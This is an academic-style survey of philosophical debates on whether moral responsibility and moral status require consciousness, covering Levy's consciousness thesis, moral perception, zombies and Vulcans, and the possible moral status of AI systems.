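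Chandra Sripada challenges the science behind the argument in *Acting from the Gut* (2015). Levy needs to show that flexible control requires the mind to combine information from many of its systems, and that only consciousness makes this possible. According to Hatcher, Sripada rejects the first claim, while Liad Mudrik and colleagues reject the second. If Sripada is right, an unconscious process might respond flexibly to reasons without drawing on all of the agent's values, so being unaware would not mean the agent lacked control.

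Levy replied to Sripada in a symposium on the book, but the later chapter notes the disagreement without discussing it. The book's case for integration relies heavily on the rigid behaviour of people, such as sleepwalkers, who are aware of very little. Randy is awake and unaware of only one fact, so this evidence may not apply to him.

Hatcher accepts that blame requires consciousness but thinks Levy has described the requirement wrongly. In his version of the thief story, the widow's supposed poverty makes it harder for the thief to take the bag, but he takes it out of an unconscious wish to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. Hatcher says the thief may still be to blame, although none of the considerations he acts on is conscious. He proposes that a person can be to blame only for something she does because of, or in spite of, a reason she is conscious of.

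Levy can deal with a thief who hesitates, because he allows conscious information to influence thought as well as behaviour. A thief who knows the widow is poor and doesn't care is harder for Levy, since the information may not influence the thief at all. This indifference makes the thief seem more blameworthy, and Levy should adopt something like Hatcher's amendment to cover it.

In *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility* (2015), Caruso argues against Levy that if the thesis is true, people are less responsible than we think. Levy partly agrees, but doesn't accept that unconscious influences excuse nearly everyone. He discusses an experiment in which students at Princeton's seminary walked across campus to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of the students told to hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those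 with no time pressure. Levy says that the students may not have known how much the hurry affected them, but they knew what they were doing, so they could still judge it by their values. This answer works only for students who had noticed that the man might need help.

Matt King and Peter Carruthers argue that people are never conscious of their own beliefs, desires and other attitudes, so theories of responsibility should not require such consciousness. Levy, in *A role for consciousness after all*, replies that their evidence need not worry philosophers. Their argument is also a weaker objection to his thesis in the book than it might seem, because the thesis requires consciousness of facts about the act. Someone can know that she is breaking a promise without being conscious of the desire that leads her to break it.

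### Whether responsibility requires feeling

Levy's personal availability is nearly the same as access consciousness. His definition does not require that many mental systems can use the information, but he thinks they can in practice. In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) justify focusing on access by arguing that people are excused because they were unaware of the circumstances or consequences of their acts, not because the acts felt a certain way.

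Levy also argues that phenomenal consciousness is unnecessary for moral responsibility. Madva (2019) reconstructs the argument in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* using philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly as people do but feel nothing. In his version, zombies can do everything we can, including deliberate and control themselves. We can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, so zombies can too. Responsibility therefore does not require feeling.

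Madva replies that the first premise assumes what Levy needs to prove. P. F. Strawson understood responsibility through emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. A zombie can say "I'll never forgive you" or apologise, but it cannot feel resentment or guilt, so on a Strawsonian view it cannot do everything we can. Madva finds it hard to see how a being could deserve praise if it could never feel what receiving praise is like. The zombie argument will not persuade anyone who starts from Strawson's view, although someone who thinks control and understanding are sufficient for responsibility will not be persuaded by Madva's reply.

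Shepherd and Levy allow experience a larger role in moral responsibility than the zombie argument might suggest. The consciousness thesis states only a necessary condition for responsibility, so other things may matter too. Most theories of consciousness, including the global workspace theory, also aim to explain phenomenal consciousness. Even if a zombie could be responsible, humans might rely on experience to notice their reasons. Shepherd and Levy consider this possibility after discussing moral knowledge.

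In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks whether someone could build a robot that was a moral agent but had no phenomenal consciousness, and reaches a conclusion close to Levy's. Semler defines a moral agent roughly as a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Such a being must have moral concepts and be able to act intentionally, respond to moral reasons and understand why those reasons matter. Semler argues that none of this requires phenomenal consciousness.

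Believing that Switzerland is a country need not feel like anything, but it can still lead someone to pack a passport. Pain is a harder case, because a being that had never felt it would not fully understand the concept. Semler replies that such a being could still know that people want pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and how pain affects what they do. If the being chose a longer route home because the shorter one would injure a bystander, it would be treating the injury as a reason. It could also show understanding by explaining why an act was wrong and applying the explanation to new cases.

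Semler and Levy agree that access consciousness is necessary. Semler calls this straightforward and cites Levy's book but does not argue for it, so it is still up to Levy to answer the objections from forgetting. Levy asks what a person must be conscious of to be responsible for a particular act, while Semler asks what kind of being can be a moral agent. Randy, for example, is plainly a moral agent, whether or not he is to blame for forgetting the bourbon.

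Semler replies to worries like Madva's that some ways of praising a being without feelings would be pointless, such as praising it to make it happy, but that it could still be praiseworthy for helping a stranger because helping was right. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler allows that phenomenal consciousness makes some forms of responsibility and some relationships possible. That concession matters for blame, because Hatcher's definition of blame includes guilt among the appropriate responses to it. If deserving blame means one ought to feel guilty, a being that cannot feel guilt may be able to do wrong knowingly without being blameworthy in the full human sense.

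## Experiences of good and bad as the common link

Even if a being without feelings could be a moral agent, people may rely on experience to find out what they ought to do. Shepherd and Levy ask how experience could give anyone moral knowledge, starting with ordinary perception. Someone who sees a cloud in a blue sky finds it hard not to believe that the cloud is there, and usually has no reason to resist the belief.

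Susanna Siegel argues in *Epistemic Charge* (2015) that an experience like this counts towards how rational a person is, much as a belief does. She thinks this is because part of what it is like to see the cloud is that the cloud seems really to be there. An experience can also make someone less rational. Siegel imagines a vain performer, Vivek, who sees only approval in his audience because his vanity affects how their faces look to him. Vivek believes what he sees, but his experience may be as badly founded as his vanity.

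Whether experiences can be unreasonable could also matter in court. Suppose a man attacks a stranger who is holding something that looks to him like a gun because of an unconscious racist presumption. Under American law, the question is whether the attacker reasonably believed that he was in danger. If only the step from experience to belief has to be reasonable, perhaps he did. But if experiences themselves can be unreasonable, Siegel says, a reasonable person in his position would not have had that experience.

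### Seeing that something is wrong

Siegel's account helps with moral knowledge only if people can experience things as good or bad, and Werner argues in *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2016) that they can. He compares Norma, an ordinary adult, with Pathos, who lacks emotional empathy. Both see some young people pouring petrol over a cat to burn it. Norma reacts strongly, and her heart rate and skin conductance change. Pathos has no such reaction. Werner concludes that their experiences differ, and that the best explanation is that Norma's experience represents the burning as bad. For this argument, he assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know some of them.

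A simpler explanation is that Norma and Pathos see the same thing, but only Norma is horrified by it. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, describes how this might work. When someone sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a car park, the act looks cruel to them, but cruelty need not be part of what they literally see. It may first appear in the judgement "that was cruel". Feeling draws their attention to the right things and helps them move from what they see to the judgement.

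Werner's view also faces the looks objection. A shooting in an alley might look exactly the same to a witness whether it is murder or self-defence. Justin McBrayer replies that hot things don't all look alike either. For someone to see that a thing is hot, its look only has to accompany heat most of the time. Shepherd and Levy accept that this may work for heat, but ask which look is supposed to accompany wrongness.

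Shepherd and Levy find a possible answer in Chudnoff's *Moral Perception* (2015). Chudnoff compares seeing that an iguana is in distress, seeing that someone is wrongfully harming it, and "seeing" that torturing animals is wrong. Most defenders of moral perception think that seeing the wrongful harm is like seeing the distress. Chudnoff thinks that in at least some cases it is closer to grasping the general truth about torture.

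Chudnoff holds that an experience can be someone's whole basis for knowing something only if it makes them aware of what makes it true. In his example, a cook may learn from a chime that her oven is hot enough, but she isn't directly aware of the inside of the oven. If a passer-by ought to help a stranger, part of what makes this true is a general duty to help others, which nobody can see. The passer-by sees that the stranger needs help, that she is able to give it, and that nothing apparent stands in the way, and intuition presents the duty to her. She need not have believed in the duty beforehand, so she could learn something new about morality from such an experience.

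Shepherd and Levy think this can avoid the looks objection, since wrong acts no longer need to look alike. It doesn't help much in the alley case, though. The witness may understand that killing is wrong unless it is needed to stop an attack, but she doesn't know who attacked whom, and she can't learn that from a moral intuition.

### Whether the feeling does any work

In a footnote, Shepherd and Levy raise a worry that applies to all these proposals. An experience may support a moral belief because of the information it contains, or because it reliably tracks the facts, while what it is like to have the experience makes no difference. They consider the worry serious but do not try to answer it.

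Other work on intuition makes it more pressing. In *Perception and Intuition of Evaluative Properties*, Lyons doubts that people perceptually experience many evaluative properties but thinks they often intuit them, in the everyday sense of knowing something without knowing how they know it. He thinks the resulting judgements have much the same standing as perceptual ones would. Intuition in this sense doesn't require a special kind of experience. Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, argues that moral intuition can be explained without positing a distinct, perception-like state.

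On the other side, Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, points to people with blindsight, who can reliably detect an object in a blind part of their visual field when asked to guess. Since they have no experience of the object, they do not seem justified in believing it is there. This suggests reliability is not enough for justification. But they also cannot freely use the information, so they lack access consciousness of the object as well as phenomenal consciousness, and the case does not show which one justification requires.

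McGrath's middle position seems right about feeling. She compares Maria von Herbert, who had studied Kant's moral philosophy and wrote to him that she felt a vast emptiness inside her, to someone who has read everything about colour but never seen any. Maria may know what morality requires, but she lacks the most direct way of being aware of it. Still, people can make justified moral judgements without feeling anything, just as someone can learn from a text message that a friend is wearing a blue shirt. If so, Pathos could know that burning the cat is wrong.

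### Back to responsibility

Shepherd and Levy see two ways in which moral experience might bear on responsibility. Philosophers who emphasise control could say that Norma's experience puts her in touch with a reason to stop the burning and so lets her act on it. Experience would then have the role that Levy gives to access consciousness. Philosophers who emphasise quality of will could say that what people notice and feel shows what they value. Just as Vivek's experience may count against him as a rational person, a pattern of moral experience might count for or against someone morally, and make it appropriate to resent or admire them.

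Shepherd and Levy only sketch these ideas, which seem to conflict over Pathos. If he stands by while the cat burns, then on the first idea he may have a partial excuse, because he is out of touch with a reason that Norma can feel. On the second, his coldness may itself be a ground for blame. McGrath's view weakens the excuse, since Pathos could know the reason in some other way. Anyone who blames him for his coldness would still have to explain why a deficit he did not choose should count against him.

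In their conclusion, Shepherd and Levy propose that evaluative experience may connect consciousness with moral status, moral knowledge and moral responsibility. Pleasure and pain seem to have value in themselves, which could give a being moral status. In other experiences, things seem good or bad, or acts seem required or permitted, and these experiences might contribute to moral knowledge and perhaps to responsibility. But Shepherd and Levy acknowledge an "anti-phenomenalist thread" in the chapter. Levy explains higher moral status and responsibility mainly through access to information, and feeling may contribute nothing to moral knowledge.

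Another difficulty is that the proposal puts two different things under one name. A headache is bad in itself but does not present anything as morally bad. Someone who calmly grasps that a tax is unfair has an experience that presents the tax as bad but need not be unpleasant. Norma's horror is unpleasant and also presents something as morally bad, which makes the two easy to confuse. If pleasure and pain matter for moral status while calm moral insight is enough for moral knowledge, experiences of good and bad connect the two only weakly.

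### Vulcans

One way to test the proposal is to imagine a being that has conscious thoughts about what is good but never feels good or bad. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls such beings Vulcans, after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act consciously, and they may want to advance science or help their families, but they feel no pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that nobody should kill five Vulcans to save one human.

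If Chalmers is right, affective experience is not necessary for moral status. He supports this by considering people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is odd that losing those faint feelings would make an enormous moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than others, which Chalmers finds obviously false.

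This is a good argument against making moral status proportional to strength of feeling. It is less effective against someone who thinks that nothing can matter to a being without feeling, because the step from a little feeling to none is then more than a small change in amount. Chalmers suggests that conscious thought may be necessary and sufficient for full moral status, so one could likewise ask him why the difference between very little conscious thought and none should matter so much.

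David DeGrazia considers angels that do what is right but feel nothing about it. He thinks they have no moral status because they have nothing at stake. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* (2024), Shepherd is drawn to both reactions, so he asks what could explain why a Vulcan matters, if it does.

Consciousness alone is a poor explanation. Shepherd agrees with the philosopher Andrew Lee that a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness adds nothing of value to an otherwise empty world. Adding sounds, textures and more colours seems unlikely to change this if none of them has value either. Shepherd imagines a lump of lab-grown brain tissue that passively has a long series of vivid visual experiences, and doubts that it would have interests.

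Jonathan Birch suggests that the Vulcan matters because it consciously registers whether its projects are going well. Shepherd replies that a philosophical zombie can register this too, without any experience. To answer him, Birch would have to say what registering it consciously adds.

Shepherd thinks the best answer is acquaintance, the kind of direct awareness a person has of her own headache. A Vulcan might matter because consciousness acquaints it with valuable things. But many philosophers think that people are acquainted only with their own experiences, and few of a Vulcan's experiences seem valuable. On one test, someone is acquainted with a thing only if she can't doubt that it exists and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it doesn't. A beautiful sunset fails this test, since it might be a hallucination, and so does a friend's kindness.

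### From acquaintance to zombies

A mind can be in what Shepherd calls "cognitive contact" with valuable things through acquaintance, but also through knowledge gained from inference, imagination or what other people say. A zombie could apparently know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and plan accordingly. Shepherd finds it compelling that such a being deserves a chance to carry out its plans. Anyone who thinks that Vulcans matter because they are acquainted with valuable things would have to explain why knowing about those things is not enough.

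Declan Smithies would deny that zombies know anything. He argues that a mental state can play a rational role only if we can introspect it, and that introspection requires consciousness. Shepherd replies that a system, conscious or not, could have something that works just like human introspection. He also cites evidence that people's unconscious beliefs and intentions play rational roles without any introspection.

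Another argument for the moral status of zombies is based on agency. Luke Roelofs proposes that a being has moral status if conscious states motivate it, which would include Vulcans and exclude zombies. Roelofs adds that empathy with zombies is a mistake, because they claim to have feelings they do not have. Shepherd responds by imagining a zombie version of a Vulcan, which makes no such claims and asks others only to respect its goals and plans. He finds no good reason to owe empathy to the Vulcan but not to its zombie counterpart.

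This is very different from Shepherd's 2018 theory, on which only conscious, affective parts of a mental life have intrinsic value. He now finds it plausible that a few experiences without affect are valuable, such as a sense of selflessness in intense meditation. More importantly, he allows that a zombie could have moral status even if its mental states had no intrinsic value and its life could not go well or badly for it. A mind's moral importance would then not have to come from the value of its experiences. Shepherd is tempted by this view but not committed to it. He concludes that any of three views is reasonable: that moral status requires affect, that it requires only consciousness, or that it requires neither.

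### The case for keeping consciousness

Shepherd had already lost some confidence in his earlier view a year before. In *Non-human moral status* (2023), he argues that the judgement that moral status requires consciousness is not secure enough to guide policy. In *Defending Sentientism* (2023), Veit and Browning reply to each of his three main arguments.

One of these concerns illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. If illusionism is true, people must have moral status for some other reason. Veit and Browning answer that illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish do not deny that people suffer, only that suffering has the special properties philosophers attribute to it. This correction is fair, but it creates a difficulty for them. Suffering without those properties may consist entirely in how a mind functions, in which case zombies would suffer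 too, since they function as people do.

Shepherd also argues that people know their minds by introspection, which shows them only what is conscious. When they imagine a zombie and find nothing of value there, they may simply have no access to its mental life. Veit and Browning reply that this gives no reason to think unconscious states matter. They point out that simple machines evaluate things, and hardly anyone worries about them. Veit and Browning are right that ignorance is not evidence of value, but Shepherd needs only the weaker conclusion that people should be less sure that unconscious states don't matter.

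Shepherd's remaining argument appeals to goods other than pleasure, such as knowledge, achievement and caring relationships. He imagines exterminating an unconscious creature to clear a field for a mediocre music festival. If the creature is as simple as a snail, many people may not mind. But if it raises its young, forms friendships and pursues long-term plans, Shepherd leans towards thinking it deserves protection, even though it is also unconscious.

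Veit and Browning object that nobody agrees on a list of such goods and that imposing one on others is paternalistic. Their best point is that knowledge and friendship could be good for conscious beings without being good for beings that aren't conscious. A theory of what makes a life go well therefore doesn't have to determine which beings have lives that can go well. Shepherd's example still has some force, because it is uncomfortable to say that the creature's care for its young doesn't matter at all. But the example relies on an intuition about a mind that, by his own argument, people can't properly imagine.

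Shepherd wants rules that protect beings for their consciousness and also on other grounds, such as their ability to plan or form relationships. One of his examples is DishBrain, a system in which neurons grown on a silicon chip reportedly learned to play a version of the video game *Pong*. Existing rules for research on human tissue were not designed for things that might pursue goals.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is probably necessary for moral status, and he tests this with trolley cases. If a trolley will hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he would save the human. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, he has no clear intuition, but in practice he would save the zombies in case they do matter morally. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken, a thousand zombies have as much expected moral weight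 as the chicken.

Chalmers allows that zombies may have desires and even some degree of moral status. To explain why consciousness should still matter so much, he suggests that things are genuinely meaningful only to conscious beings, perhaps because consciousness acquaints them with reality. This is the kind of explanation Shepherd asked for, but it is incomplete. Chalmers calls it speculative, and he does not show why knowing about its children and plans could not make them meaningful to a zombie.

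The disagreement over affect could have practical consequences for artificial intelligence. Chalmers thinks AI systems might become conscious before they can feel pleasure or pain. It could be acceptable to treat such systems as tools if moral status requires affect, but doing so could be a moral catastrophe if consciousness is enough.

Mogensen offers a different explanation of why Vulcans matter. He imagines Artemis, who governs her life by rational reflection but has no feelings. He argues that nothing can be good or bad for her, because what is good for someone must be able to move them. But others can still wrong her, because she is autonomous. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew even if the protein would be good for the housemate, and Mogensen thinks we must respect Artemis's autonomy in the same way.

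Mogensen leaves open whether a zombie could be autonomous. He says autonomy involves forming beliefs rationally, and he is inclined to think that perception justifies beliefs partly through the way experience presents the world. If so, a zombie could not have the rationality that autonomy requires, and Shepherd's claim that a zombie knows which things are valuable would also be in doubt. If information or reliability is enough to justify beliefs, as in Shepherd and Levy's footnote, the case for zombies' moral status is much stronger.
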